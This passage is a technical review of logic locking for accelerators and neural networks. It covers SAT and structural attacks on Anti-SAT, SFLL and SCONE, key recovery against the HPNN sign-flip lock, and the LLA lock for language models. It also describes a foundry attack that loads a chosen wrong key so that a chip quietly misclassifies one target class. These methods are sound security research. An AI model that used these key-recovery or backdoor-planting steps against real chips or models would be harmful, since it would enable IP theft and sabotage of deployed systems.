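Anti-SAT splits its key into two halves. The circuit combines the input with the first half and feeds the result into a block that outputs 1 for only one value. It combines the input with the second half and feeds that into a block that outputs 0 for the same value and 1 for all others. An AND gate combines the two blocks' outputs. In the simplest version, the correct keys are those whose halves match. The blocks then always give opposite outputs, so the AND gate outputs 0. If the halves differ, the AND gate outputs 1 for exactly one input, which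 flips a wire in the main circuit. With an *n*-bit input, the attacker has to try all 2ⁿ inputs to rule out every wrong key.

Thornton measured how slow this is on the same adder with a 24-bit key. With a lock of this type, each of 300 queries ruled out exactly one key, leaving 16,776,916 possible keys.

However, the attacker may not need the exact key. AppSAT, a variant of the SAT attack, stops early once it has a key whose error rate is below a chosen target. As *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) explains, locks with rare errors are easy targets because a nearly right key hardly ever fails in normal use. An approximate attack also makes the double lock described above much less useful, because it can solve the lock with frequent errors and ignore the other one.

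This is a serious weakness for an accelerator. Consider a multiplier that takes two 16-bit numbers, locked so that each wrong key gives a wrong product for only one of about 4.3 billion input pairs. A neural network adds up thousands of products and often gives the same answer when some of them are slightly off. Unless the affected pair comes up often, a randomly chosen key would probably work well enough to run the network. Liu (2020), in *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, argues that because of this tolerance, existing locks cannot both make a network fail and keep the SAT attack exponentially slow. Locks that flip the signs of whole neurons cause much larger errors, but they protect the model rather than the circuit.

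### Testing the trade-off on a multiplier

Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) lets the designer choose how often a wrong key causes errors. The designer picks some input patterns to protect and builds a circuit that gives the wrong output for them. A second circuit, the restore unit, compares each input with the key and flips the output back when they match. The right key therefore contains the protected patterns.

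In the version that Liu and colleagues examined, there are *c* protected patterns, each of which specifies *k* bits of the input. The formulas are

error rate of a wrong key = *c* · 2⁻ᵏ

probability that the SAT attack succeeds within *q* rounds = *q* · 2^(⌈log₂*c*⌉ − *k*)

where ⌈log₂*c*⌉ is the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. Take *k* = 20. With one protected pattern, a wrong key fails on about one input in a million, and an attacker who runs 1,000 rounds has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. With 1,024 patterns, a wrong key fails on about one input in a thousand, but the attacker's chance rises to about 98 percent.

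Liu and colleagues looked for a setting that was good enough on both counts. They locked the multiplier from a 32-bit 80386 processor in many different ways and modified a processor simulator so that the multiplier returned a random result whenever a wrong key would have spoiled the input. They then ran nine general-purpose programs on the simulated processor, as well as neural networks for five image-recognition datasets, from handwritten digits to the large ImageNet collection.

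They found no such setting. To visibly reduce accuracy in the most error-tolerant tests, they had to make errors so common that the SAT attack needed at most about 1,000 rounds, which an attacker could finish in minutes.

This was a simulation of a general-purpose processor, and an accelerator that uses lower-precision numbers might react differently. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how long each one takes. To make every round slow, some locks add circuitry that is difficult for solvers, such as an encryption block or a large switching network. Liu and colleagues consider these additions too big for most circuits.

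Locking a multiplier also has the same drawback as camouflaging one, because the attacker already knows what it does. If it uses a standard number format, the attacker can compute the correct outputs on an ordinary computer, so even a foundry that has not yet bought a working chip has an oracle for that block.

### Strong Anti-SAT

Liu and colleagues' scheme, Strong Anti-SAT, keeps errors rare overall but makes sure that they fall on inputs that matter, which the researchers call critical inputs.

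To find the critical inputs, the team corrupted every calculation that used one particular weight value, measured how much accuracy the network lost, and repeated this for other values. Most networks have a similar distribution of weights, with some values far more common than others, so the same critical inputs can work for many models. This is important if the chip's designer doesn't know which models customers will run.

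The lock is an Anti-SAT block with an extra circuit in front that treats the critical inputs differently. With two critical inputs, A and B, wrong keys that start with 1 could produce a wrong output for A, and those that start with 0 could do so for B. In general, the lock divides the wrong keys equally among *m* critical inputs, so each has an input error rate of 1/*m*. Every other input has a rate of only 2⁻ⁿ.

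The expected number of rounds follows from a short argument. The attack can't finish until it has queried all *m* critical inputs, because each of them has some wrong keys that no other input exposes. Each of the remaining 2ⁿ − *m* inputs exposes only keys that one particular critical input would also expose. The solver will query such an input only if it comes up before that critical input, which happens half the time if the solver picks at random. The expected total is therefore

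E[λ] = *m* + (2ⁿ − *m*)/2 = (2ⁿ + *m*)/2

For a 32-bit input and four critical inputs, the expected number of rounds is about 2.1 billion. This is very close to the lower bound of 1/γ, because the average error rate γ is about 2/2ⁿ. The designer can also split the critical inputs among *l* blocks, which raises the expected number of rounds to (*l* · 2ⁿ + *m*)/(*l* + 1).

Liu and colleagues ran the real attack on a smaller version in which the lock used 14 input bits. The number of rounds it took was close to the formula's prediction. Raising the number of critical inputs from 4 to 32 weakened SFLL but not Strong Anti-SAT. Wrong keys also seriously damaged both the ordinary programs and the neural networks. Strong Anti-SAT needed on average 1.9 percent more area than SFLL.

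The large number of rounds depends on the solver picking inputs at random. Together, the *m* critical inputs expose every wrong key, so an attacker who knew them could finish in *m* rounds, or four instead of 2.1 billion.

Liu and colleagues recognise that an attacker might look for these inputs by watching the multiplier through the chip's test wiring, and they suggest scrambling or disabling that wiring. But an attacker might not need it, because the designer picks critical inputs partly for being common in many neural networks, and anyone can download a few public networks and count how often each value appears. Querying the most common values first would probably find most of the critical inputs quickly. Even if the attacker missed one, any key that gave the right result for all the common values would be good enough to run most models.

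### Removing the lock

An attacker with the netlist can also try to remove the lock. Anti-SAT's AND gate outputs 0 for almost every input and key, which is unusual for a wire in a working circuit, so software that estimates how often each wire carries a 1 can find it. The attacker then disconnects the block and replaces it with a constant 0 to recover the original circuit. The same attack works on Strong Anti-SAT.

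Liu and colleagues therefore designed a robust variant. They invert the main circuit's behaviour at the critical inputs, much as SFLL does, and invert the lock's output at the same inputs. The two changes cancel out while both parts are present, so a SAT attack needs as many rounds as with the original design, and a wrong key causes as much damage. If the attacker removes the lock, the circuit still fails on the critical inputs.

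The altered circuit can also reveal which inputs are protected. In a large circuit, changing one bit of the input usually leaves a given output bit unchanged. But if the designer has inverted the output for one particular input, changing almost any bit of that input will change the output. Sweeney et al., in *Sensitivity Analysis of Locked Circuits*, used a solver to search SFLL circuits for such unusually sensitive inputs, and Liu and colleagues report that the search found the protected inputs in many test circuits. A designer can avoid this by protecting only inputs that are no more sensitive than usual after the change. The robust variant needs the same precaution, so its critical inputs must both damage a neural network and have ordinary sensitivity.

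SCONE, a more recent scheme presented at a design conference in 2025, widens the circuit's input in an attempt to strengthen SFLL. It adds *m* inputs to the original *n*, and each added input is the XOR of some of the originals. With three original inputs, for example, two added inputs could be *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *x*₂ XOR *x*₃. SCONE's inventors argued that an attacker would have to search 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possibilities instead of 2ⁿ.

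A year later, *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) showed that the extra inputs do not enlarge the search. Someone who knows the original inputs can calculate the added ones, so there are still only 2ⁿ valid combinations.

If the chip contains the circuit that calculates the added inputs, an attacker can also recover their exact formulas from the netlist. The attacker sets one original input to 1 and the rest to 0, sees which added inputs become 1, and repeats this for each original input. Saha and colleagues used a general version of this method and recovered every formula in every circuit they tried. On an ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor, recovering 200 added inputs took under two minutes, and recovering 400 took under four.

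The attack removes SCONE's extra layer but does not find the key, so the SFLL-style lock underneath remains in place. Saha and colleagues propose mixing AND gates into the formulas. Their modified version resisted every attack they tried, though they say this is not a proof of security. They also conclude more generally that a lock can resist the SAT attack in theory and still leave revealing traces in the finished netlist. In this field, "provably secure" has usually meant only that someone has proved something about the SAT attack, which is a much weaker claim than cryptographers mean by the term.

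### Guessing the key from the circuit's structure

Some attacks need only the netlist, so a foundry could use them before any working chip goes on sale. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) describes several.

Design software moves inverters around and merges gates as it optimises the circuit, which in principle hides the link between gate types and key bits. But the software follows fixed rules, and its changes stay close to the key gate. An attacker can lock thousands of circuits with known keys, run them through the same software, and train a machine-learning model to recognise the patterns that go with a 0 or a 1. The OMLA attack works this way.

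SCOPE uses the design software to re-optimise the circuit with one key bit fixed at 0, records the circuit's size and power use, then repeats the process with the bit fixed at 1. A wrong bit often makes part of the circuit redundant, so the software can delete more gates.

Some newer locks replace XOR gates with selectors, which use a key bit to choose between the true wire and a decoy. The designer can connect the two wires in either order, so an attacker can't infer the key bit from the gate itself. However, the MuxLink attack predicts the true wire from the surrounding connections, and Karn and colleagues report that it predicts up to 100 percent of the key bits correctly on some of these locks.

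A different approach uses software to encrypt the list of gate types with a standard cipher, build the scrambled circuit that results, and add a second circuit to correct its outputs. In tests by the design's developers, OMLA and SCOPE did no better than guessing. MuxLink reached about 70 percent on some of the larger circuits, in a worst-case test that gave it the scrambled and correcting circuits separately.

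Karn and colleagues left attacks that use a working chip for future work. They argue that resisting an attacker without one is more impressive, because that attacker needs fewer resources. This seems backwards, since an attacker with a chip can use all the same methods and more. In their design, as they describe it, the final key only decides whether each output is inverted. An attacker could therefore run one input through both a working chip and the locked circuit, compare the outputs, and see which ones to flip.

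General-purpose language models can now guess some keys too. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) locked three small circuits with XOR and XNOR gates and asked several models for the keys. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol got the whole key right in 69 of 120 replies and broke each of the six locks at least once. Anthropic's Claude models got it right in only 6 of 150. GPT-6.1-sol also succeeded in 27 of 80 replies on unpublished circuits, so it wasn't just remembering them. But the keys were only 8 or 16 bits long, and the largest of the three original circuits had 882 gates.

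Without a working chip, the attacker can't tell which guesses are right. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is correct, since in one case a model gave the same wrong key ten times out of ten. Guesses are easy to check with a working chip. Thornton found that in seven of eight published circuits with 32-bit keys, a typical random query eliminated at least 87 percent of the possible keys, so a few queries would usually expose a wrong guess.

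Efe and colleagues also tested locks that open only after the chip receives a secret sequence of inputs following startup. In 52 of 60 replies, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, worked out a sequence that unlocked the circuit. The netlist has to contain the logic that recognises the sequence, so the model could read it.

### Using a wrong key to plant a backdoor

Xu and colleagues found that a lock can help someone sabotage the accelerator it protects. In their attack, a foundry makes extra chips, loads them with a carefully chosen wrong key, and sells them. The chips process most inputs correctly but misclassify one kind of input, such as a particular person's face or a certain traffic sign.

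The attack takes advantage of locks with rare errors. With such a lock on a neuron, a wrong key distorts the neuron's output only within a narrow range of values, and the choice of key determines where that range is. The locked neuron computes

output = *g*(*f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*); *k*)

where *g* leaves the value unchanged if *k* is the right key. The attacker wants the distortion to fall on values that the neuron produces for the target class and rarely produces for anything else.

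Xu and colleagues found a suitable key by treating it as one more weight. They froze all the real weights, changed the labels on examples of the target class, and used ordinary neural network training to adjust the key until the network got those examples wrong. The foundry needs a working chip with usable test wiring, but it doesn't need to know the right key or the values of the weights.

The team simulated this on three image classifiers, with a lock on one neuron in each. In the largest, ResNeXt29, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percentage points on the target class and by only 1.7 on the other classes. The smallest network had more side effects. In one test, its accuracy fell by 37 points on the target class and by 22 on another class.

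The attacker had little control over which wrong answer the chip gave. When Xu and colleagues tried to steer the errors towards a chosen class, they raised its probability by only about one percentage point. The method might therefore greatly help someone who just wanted a camera to stop recognising them, but it would be little help in passing as a particular employee. A buyer who tested the chip on every class would also notice that its accuracy on one of them had collapsed.

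These networks are tiny by current standards, and one neuron in a large model probably matters much less. But a real accelerator uses the same hardware for many neurons, so a single wrong key would affect all of them. Xu and colleagues tested this with up to five neurons sharing the locked hardware, and in ResNeXt29 the attack worked as well as before. They did not test locks that spread their errors more widely. Such a lock would probably make a poor backdoor, because a wrong key would damage every class, but it would also be easier to break with the SAT attack.

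## Locking a network's neurons with a key

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), a scheme for publishing a locked model openly. It protects the model rather than the accelerator's circuit, using a secret key to flip the signs of some neurons. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered the entire key in every test they ran. Several of them later designed LLA, the lock for language models mentioned earlier.

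### One key bit, one sign

HPNN selects some neurons in the hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output, and gives each of them a key bit *K*. The bit acts on the neuron's total just before the activation function:

*z* = (−1)ᴷ (*Ax* + *b*)

*x* is the list of numbers from the previous layer, *A* holds the neuron's weights and *b* is its bias. The total stays the same if *K* is 0 and changes sign if *K* is 1. The neuron then applies ReLU as usual.

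Suppose a neuron's total should be 2, so that its output is also 2. With the wrong key bit, the total becomes −2, and ReLU turns that into 0. If the total should be −2, the neuron outputs 2 instead of 0. A wrong bit therefore switches a neuron on when it should be off, and vice versa. The error in the output always equals the absolute value of the total.

The scheme needs little extra hardware. *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes it as a change to the multiply-accumulate units of a TPU-like accelerator, with the key embedded in the chip. In the usual binary format, negating a number means flipping all its bits and adding 1. A row of XOR gates controlled by the key bit can do the flipping, which leaves only the addition of 1.

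### Training with the key in place

The owner chooses the key first and then trains the network with the sign flips active. The 2023 survey *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* notes that this requires a modified training algorithm but doesn't reduce the network's accuracy or its ability to learn.

There is no loss because −(*Ax* + *b*) equals (−*A*)*x* + (−*b*), so a neuron with a key bit of 1 behaves exactly like an ordinary neuron whose weights and bias have the opposite sign. Training with the key just produces the negated weights.

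An owner could therefore also lock an existing model without retraining it, by negating the weights and bias of every neuron whose key bit is 1. In their later paper on LLA, Li and colleagues count the extra training as a disadvantage of HPNN, but by this arithmetic the owner could avoid it.

For each locked neuron, the key hides only whether to negate the weights and bias. A thief who sees the weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4 knows that the true neuron has either those values or −0.5, 1 and −4. The thief can easily try both options for one neuron, but 128 locked neurons allow 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try.

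### Wrong keys and a thief who retrains

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that using a locked model without the key lowered its accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset. A drop of that size would leave a model that scored 90 percent with an accuracy of about 10 to 17 percent, at or near the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

They also considered a thief who has some training data and tries to repair the locked model by training it further. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a competing lock, reports that with 10 percent of the original training data, the thief reached 82.43 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 78.53 percent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

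Those models are usable, but the thief could also have ignored the published weights and trained a new network on the same data. The lock fails only if the published weights give the thief a head start. According to Li and colleagues, the HPNN paper found that they don't, because repairing a model from a random wrong key took more computation than training one from scratch. HPNN seems to work against this thief, but it can't make up for the owner losing control of the data.

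### Scrambling every parameter instead

Alam and colleagues' lock, which they extended in 2022 under the name NN-Lock, changes every parameter in the network instead of the signs of some neurons. For each parameter *w*, written in binary, the owner computes

*w*′ = S[*w* XOR *k*]

and publishes *w*′. S is an S-box, a fixed lookup table that swaps each pattern of bits for another in an irregular way. Alam and colleagues took theirs from AES, the standard encryption method. Every parameter has its own key *k*, and all of these keys come from one master key, so the chip has to store only the master key. To run the model, the chip looks up *w*′ in the reverse table and applies the XOR again.

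The team tested this on three small image classifiers, the largest with about 1.25 million parameters. The right key left accuracy unchanged. With a hundred random wrong keys, accuracy averaged between 9.67 and 10.47 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy also never rose above guessing when a simulated thief retrained the locked models with 10 percent of the training data.

The retraining result looks better than HPNN's, but it probably isn't a good measure of how well a thief could do. Scrambled parameters may be a terrible starting point for training, since randomly changing the bits of a floating-point number can make it enormous. A sensible thief would discard them and train a new network on the same data, which would easily beat guessing.

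NN-Lock is closer to encryption than HPNN is, and it shares some of encryption's drawbacks. The chip must unscramble every parameter for every query, which noticeably slowed the largest of the three networks in software, although parallel hardware would help. The true parameters also exist briefly inside the chip. The scrambling is much simpler than full AES, which repeats this kind of step many times and mixes the results. An attacker who learned a few true parameters could work backwards to their keys. Because the AES method of expanding a master key is reversible, those keys might be enough to recover the master key in a straightforward implementation.

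NN-Lock hides the size of each weight as well as its sign. The 2024 attack on HPNN relies on reading weight sizes.

### Finding one key bit

Li and colleagues found a way to test one neuron at a time because they could not simply reuse the SAT attack from ordinary logic locking. ReLU networks calculate with real numbers, and describing a whole deep network to a solver would make the problem far too large.

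The attack exploits the shape of ReLU, which is flat below zero and slopes upward above it. If a neuron's total is exactly zero, a slight change to that total affects the output in only one direction, and the key bit determines whether that direction is up or down.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. According to the published weights, the target neuron's total is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4 and its neighbour's total is *x*₁ + *x*₂. The network's output is five times the target's output plus the neighbour's output. The attacker finds the target's key bit as follows.

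1. **Find an input that puts the target at zero.** The attacker picks a random straight line through the space of possible inputs and looks for two points where the target's total has opposite signs. If *x*₁ stays at 1, the total is *x*₂ − 2, which is −2 when *x*₂ is 0 and 1 when *x*₂ is 3. Repeatedly halving the gap leads to *x*₂ = 2. This takes no queries, because the attacker has the weights. The unknown key bit doesn't matter, because zero has no sign to flip.
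2. **Find a direction that moves only the target.** Raising *x*₁ and lowering *x*₂ by the same amount leaves the neighbour's total alone and raises the target's by that amount.
3. **Query the working chip at the zero point and a small step to either side of it.**
4. **See which step changed the output.**

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Target's total before the flip | Output if *K* = 0 | Output if *K* = 1 |
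|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | 0.1 | **3.5** | 3 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | −0.1 | 3 | **3.5** |

The neighbour contributes 3 in every row. With a key bit of 1, it would contribute 0 in every row, and the jump of 0.5 would still appear in the same place, so the attacker can test the target without knowing the neighbour's bit. The key bits of later layers don't matter either, because the attacker only has to see whether the output changes, whatever the size or direction.

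Earlier layers do matter, because they determine what reaches the target. The attack therefore starts with the first hidden layer and works forward. Near any given input, each ReLU is either on or off, so everything up to layer *i* reduces to a single matrix:

Âᵢ = *A*ᵢ *D*ᵢ₋₁ Âᵢ₋₁, starting from Â₁ = *A*₁

*A*ᵢ now holds the weights of the whole layer. *D* multiplies each neuron's row by 0 if the neuron is off, and by 1 or −1, depending on its key bit, if it is on. The attacker then looks for a direction *v* that satisfies

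Âᵢ *v* = *e*ⱼ

where *e*ⱼ is a list with a 1 for the target neuron and a 0 for every other neuron in the layer. Standard software solves this by least squares. In the small example, *v* is (1, −1).

Occasionally neither step changes the output, because every route from the target to the output passes through a neuron that is off. The attacker then finds another zero point and tries again. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare, since a neuron in a modern network usually feeds many others.

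### When the attacker can't move one neuron alone

If the example had a third neuron whose total is *x*₁, the direction (1, −1) would change that neuron too. With only two inputs to adjust, no direction changes the target neuron without also changing at least one of its neighbours. The same problem arises whenever a layer has more neurons than the input or some earlier layer. Neurons that are off make it worse because they pass nothing on, and in a network with random weights, about half of each layer is off for any given input.

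For the bits that this leaves unresolved, Li and colleagues turn to training. They replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number *K*′ between −1 and 1:

*z* = *K*′ (*Ax* + *b*)

They then query the working chip with random inputs and record its outputs. They freeze all the weights and adjust only the *K*′ values until the locked network's outputs match the recorded ones as closely as possible. A positive *K*′ means the key bit is 0, and a negative one means it is 1. Xu and colleagues found their backdoor keys in much the same way.

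On its own, training works only for short keys on small networks. It recovered all 32 bits in two such cases. On the two largest networks, it got only 55 to 59 percent of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. Comparing outputs did not reveal the errors there, because the networks gave nearly the same answers with the wrong bits.

### Checking a layer before moving on

One wrong bit in an early layer would spoil the calculations for all the later ones, so the attacker checks each layer before starting on the next.

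The check uses the bends that ReLU neurons put in the network's output. In the table, three evenly spaced inputs gave outputs of 3, 3 and 3.5. These don't lie on a straight line, so the output must bend at the middle point. A neuron's bend occurs where its total is zero, which depends on the key bits of earlier layers but not on the neuron's own.

To check layer *i*, the attacker uses the recovered key to calculate where the neurons of layer *i* + 1 should have bends, then queries the working chip around each of those places. If the outputs bend there, the key for layer *i* is probably right, because a network with hundreds of inputs is very unlikely to have another bend in the same spot by chance. If the outputs lie on a flat surface, the key is probably wrong. A few bends may not be visible in the output, so Li and colleagues accept the key if they find bends for most of the neurons. The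 last hidden layer has no ReLU layer after it, so for that layer they compare the outputs of the two networks directly.

If a layer fails the check, the attacker flips its key bits one at a time, starting with the least certain, and repeats the check after each flip. The size of each bit's value in *K*′ indicates how certain the training result is for that bit. If no single flip works, the attacker tries pairs, then larger groups.

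Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key, assuming that a wrong key never passes the check. Their earlier argument shows only that a wrong key is very unlikely to pass. The proof also allows up to 2ⁿ attempts for a layer with *n* key bits, so it does not show that the procedure is fast. The experiments are better evidence of whether the procedure finds a correct key and how quickly.

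### Twelve keys recovered

The team locked four kinds of network with HPNN and tested each at three key lengths. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network with two hidden layers, and LeNet is an early convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. Both classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. ResNet, with 18 layers, and the vision transformer, with 12 blocks, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The wrong-key accuracy is an average over 16 random keys.

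| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with right key | Accuracy with wrong key | Time to recover key | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 0.18 s | 156 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 0.25 s | 252 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 6.5 s | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 7.5 s | 1,262 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 s | 1,464 |
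| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 256 s | 17,296 |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 347 s | 28,096 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 s | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 954 s | 12,864 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 1,445 s | 18,912 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 6,705 s | 95,808 |

Key fidelity was 100 percent in all twelve tests. The slowest took less than two hours on a workstation with one graphics card.

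The attack is most efficient on the MLP, which has 784 inputs followed by layers of 256 and 64 neurons. Because each layer is narrower than the one before, the attacker can always change one neuron's value without changing the others in its layer. The query counts fit a formula of three queries per key bit plus 60.

The larger networks widen in places, and the attack spent most of its time on them checking and correcting. On these networks, the work required grew faster than the key's length. Going from 128 to 196 bits made the vision transformer's key about 50% longer, but recovering it took almost five times as long and five times as many queries. A much longer key might therefore resist the attack better than these results suggest, but the tests stop at 196 bits, so they don't show how quickly the work would increase beyond that.

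Publishing the weights makes the attacker's work far easier. Li and colleagues note that the best method for reconstructing a network from its outputs alone needed more than 2²¹ (about two million) queries to partially copy a network with under 1,000 neurons. Using the locked weights, they copied the 320-neuron MLP exactly with 444 queries.

The thief can then run the model on any computer, because negating the weights of every neuron whose key bit is 1 turns the published model back into an ordinary one.

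### Why wrong keys hardly hurt the larger networks

The results in the wrong-key column arguably undermine HPNN more than the attack does. With a random 196-bit key, ResNet lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so someone who only wanted to use the model could have entered a random key. Recovering the exact key would matter mainly to someone who wanted a precise copy to design inputs that fool the original.

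These figures seem to contradict the drops of 73 to 80 points that Chakraborty and colleagues reported. The difference most likely comes from the share of neurons locked. Li and colleagues placed their key bits on randomly chosen neurons. In the MLP, which has 320 hidden neurons, keys of 32, 64 and 128 bits lock 10, 20 and 40 percent of them. A random key gets about half of its bits wrong, so even the shortest key flips around 5 percent of the neurons, and accuracy collapses. An 18-layer ResNet has at least tens of thousands of neurons, so if each bit locks one neuron, 196 bits cover less than 1 percent of them. ResNets also have connections that carry data around each block of layers, which probably reduces the damage.

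A lock in the hardware can cover many more neurons with the same number of key bits because many neurons share each hardware unit, as in the backdoor tests by Xu and colleagues. If a designer put one sign flip at the bottom of each column in a 256-column array, 256 key bits would affect every neuron the array computes. Wrong keys would then severely disrupt even a large network.

But sharing key bits would also let an attacker test the same bit on many neurons, and a clear result on any one of them would be enough to reveal it. Bits recovered from one layer would unlock the others too. Li and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would probably be easier to break than a key of the same length spread over separate neurons.

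The share of locked neurons matters more as models grow. In the LLA paper, Li and colleagues argue that standard model locks stop working on large generative models, and cite two findings. Removing a quarter of the layers from Meta's Llama2-13B language model reduced its performance only slightly. In Meta's OPT-175B, more than 95 percent of the neurons in certain layers are off at any time. The second finding is weaker evidence against HPNN in particular, because a wrong key bit would switch those neurons on.

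### What the attack needs, and how far it extends

The attacker has to know the layer structure and all the locked weights, which are public by design in HPNN. They also need a working chip or cloud service that accepts any input they choose and returns the scores or probabilities for all possible answers, since a small step will rarely change the top answer. They need no training data, which makes this attacker weaker in one respect than the one HPNN's inventors considered. The algorithm also assumes the attacker knows which neurons are locked. Someone who didn't could test every neuron and get 0 for the unlocked ones, but this would take more queries.

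Li and colleagues ran both the locked network and the "chip" as software on a workstation, which leaves some practical questions open. Real accelerators often round to low-precision numbers, and a step smaller than the rounding error would change nothing. A larger step might work, but it could also cross another neuron's bend and distort the result.

All four networks used ReLU, including a vision transformer modified to use it. Many current models use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bend to look for. Flipping the sign of a neuron's total still changes the output there, because a strongly positive total passes through almost unchanged and a strongly negative one comes out close to zero. An adapted attack therefore seems feasible, but these tests don't demonstrate one.

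Li and colleagues argue that changing the details of the lock would not save it, and they consider three variations.

- **A different operation.** The key might multiply a neuron's total by some number instead of negating it. The attacker can treat the multiplier as a change to the weights of the neurons in the next layer, and look for its effect on their bends.
- **A change to one weight or bias.** This shifts the bend of one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer alone, so the attacker can test the neurons separately.
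- **Key bits in convolutional or pooling layers.** Neurons in these layers draw on only a small patch of the image, so the key bits interact less and the attacker can split the problem into smaller parts.

The argument is plausible for locks that change a few values and leave the rest of the network readable, but all twelve tests used HPNN, so it remains untested on other locks.

EdgePro, a lock for small devices presented in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), is harder to judge. It fixes the outputs of a few randomly chosen neurons at secret values and scales each layer by a secret factor. During training, the network alternates between learning correct labels with the secret values in place and learning wrong labels without them. The lock lowers accuracy by about 1 percent. A neuron with a fixed output adds the same amount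 to the next layer whatever the input, so it acts much like a changed bias. But the secrets are arbitrary numbers, so an attacker would have to measure them instead of choosing between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues report that EdgePro withstood an attacker who adjusted neurons one by one and watched the output, but they did not test anything like the bend-finding attack, which was published a year later.

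Giving each customer a different key would not contain the damage from a successful attack. *RBNN* (2021), which describes a related lock for very compact networks, has each chip combine the customer's code with a secret unique to that chip:

model key = customer's code XOR chip's secret

A code copied from one customer then won't work on another customer's chip. But every chip must derive the same model key, because there is only one published model. An attack that uses a chip's inputs and outputs finds the model key directly, so breaking one chip would unlock the model for everyone.

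Li and colleagues conclude that single key bits are not safe inside a ReLU network. They suggest building the key into the accelerator's computing units so that the bits depend on one another and affect the output more strongly. The attack succeeds largely because an attacker can find each of HPNN's key bits without knowing its neighbours.

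## Locking large language models

Li and colleagues published LLA at the AAAI conference in 2026. It largely follows the advice they gave in their attack on HPNN. Its key acts on a few neurons that are essential to a language model. The owner can lock a finished model without retraining it.

### The neurons that matter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called features. The model is a stack of blocks, usually several dozen. Each block has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. LLA locks one feed-forward module.

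In Minitron 4B, one of the models in the LLA tests, each token has 3,072 features. The feed-forward module's first matrix, *W*₁, turns these into one total for each of 9,216 neurons, and the activation function acts on each total. A second matrix, *W*₂, turns the neurons' outputs back into 3,072 numbers, which the block adds to the token's features. Many newer models have a gated version, which computes two sets of 9,216 numbers and multiplies them together before applying *W*₂.

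A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so flipping the signs of a few hundred random ones changes very little. But a few neurons are critical. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that switching off about four of them wrecked models that handle both images and text, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found much the same in 21 language models, including one with 72 billion parameters that failed after losing only three neurons.

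The likely reason is that a few features take on extreme values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some values around 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Meta's Llama2-7B, these always appeared in features 1415 and 2533. Researchers call such features outliers and trace them to certain weights in *W*₂.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting some super weights to zero in the small model OLMo-1B raised its perplexity more than 3,600-fold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions leave open. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only because they were the largest had no measurable effect. A lock that depends on outlier weights therefore has to take account of what happens when the model runs,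 not just the size of the weights.

### Choosing the neurons and spreading their effect

LLA does this by running random inputs through the model and recording the average size of each feature that the module produces. A feature counts as an outlier if its average is more than five times the mean for all features. Each neuron *j* then gets a score:

*s*ⱼ = *ū*ⱼ × Σ |*w*ⱼᵢ|, summed over the outlier features *i*

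Here, *ū*ⱼ is the average size of the neuron's output, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight in *W*₂ that connects it to feature *i*. LLA locks the neurons with the highest scores. Outliers tend to stay in the same features from one block to the next, so an unlocked earlier block could reveal those features. Li and colleagues therefore lock the first block in which outliers appear, which was the first or second block in all their test models.

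Shuffling these neurons with a secret key would not be enough. An attacker could mute each one in turn to find the few that matter most, then try every ordering of them. When Li and colleagues tested shuffling alone, some random keys left the model working fairly well because they kept most of the important neurons in place.

LLA therefore mixes the neurons' outputs before shuffling them, by rotating them with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) had used the same kind of rotation to compress language models to 4-bit numbers. The rotation removes outliers, which make such coarse rounding inaccurate.

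Suppose there are four locked neurons with outputs 20, 4, 2 and 0. Each rotated value adds or subtracts all four and halves the result:

- (20 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 13
- (20 − 4 + 2 − 0) / 2 = 9
- (20 + 4 − 2 − 0) / 2 = 11
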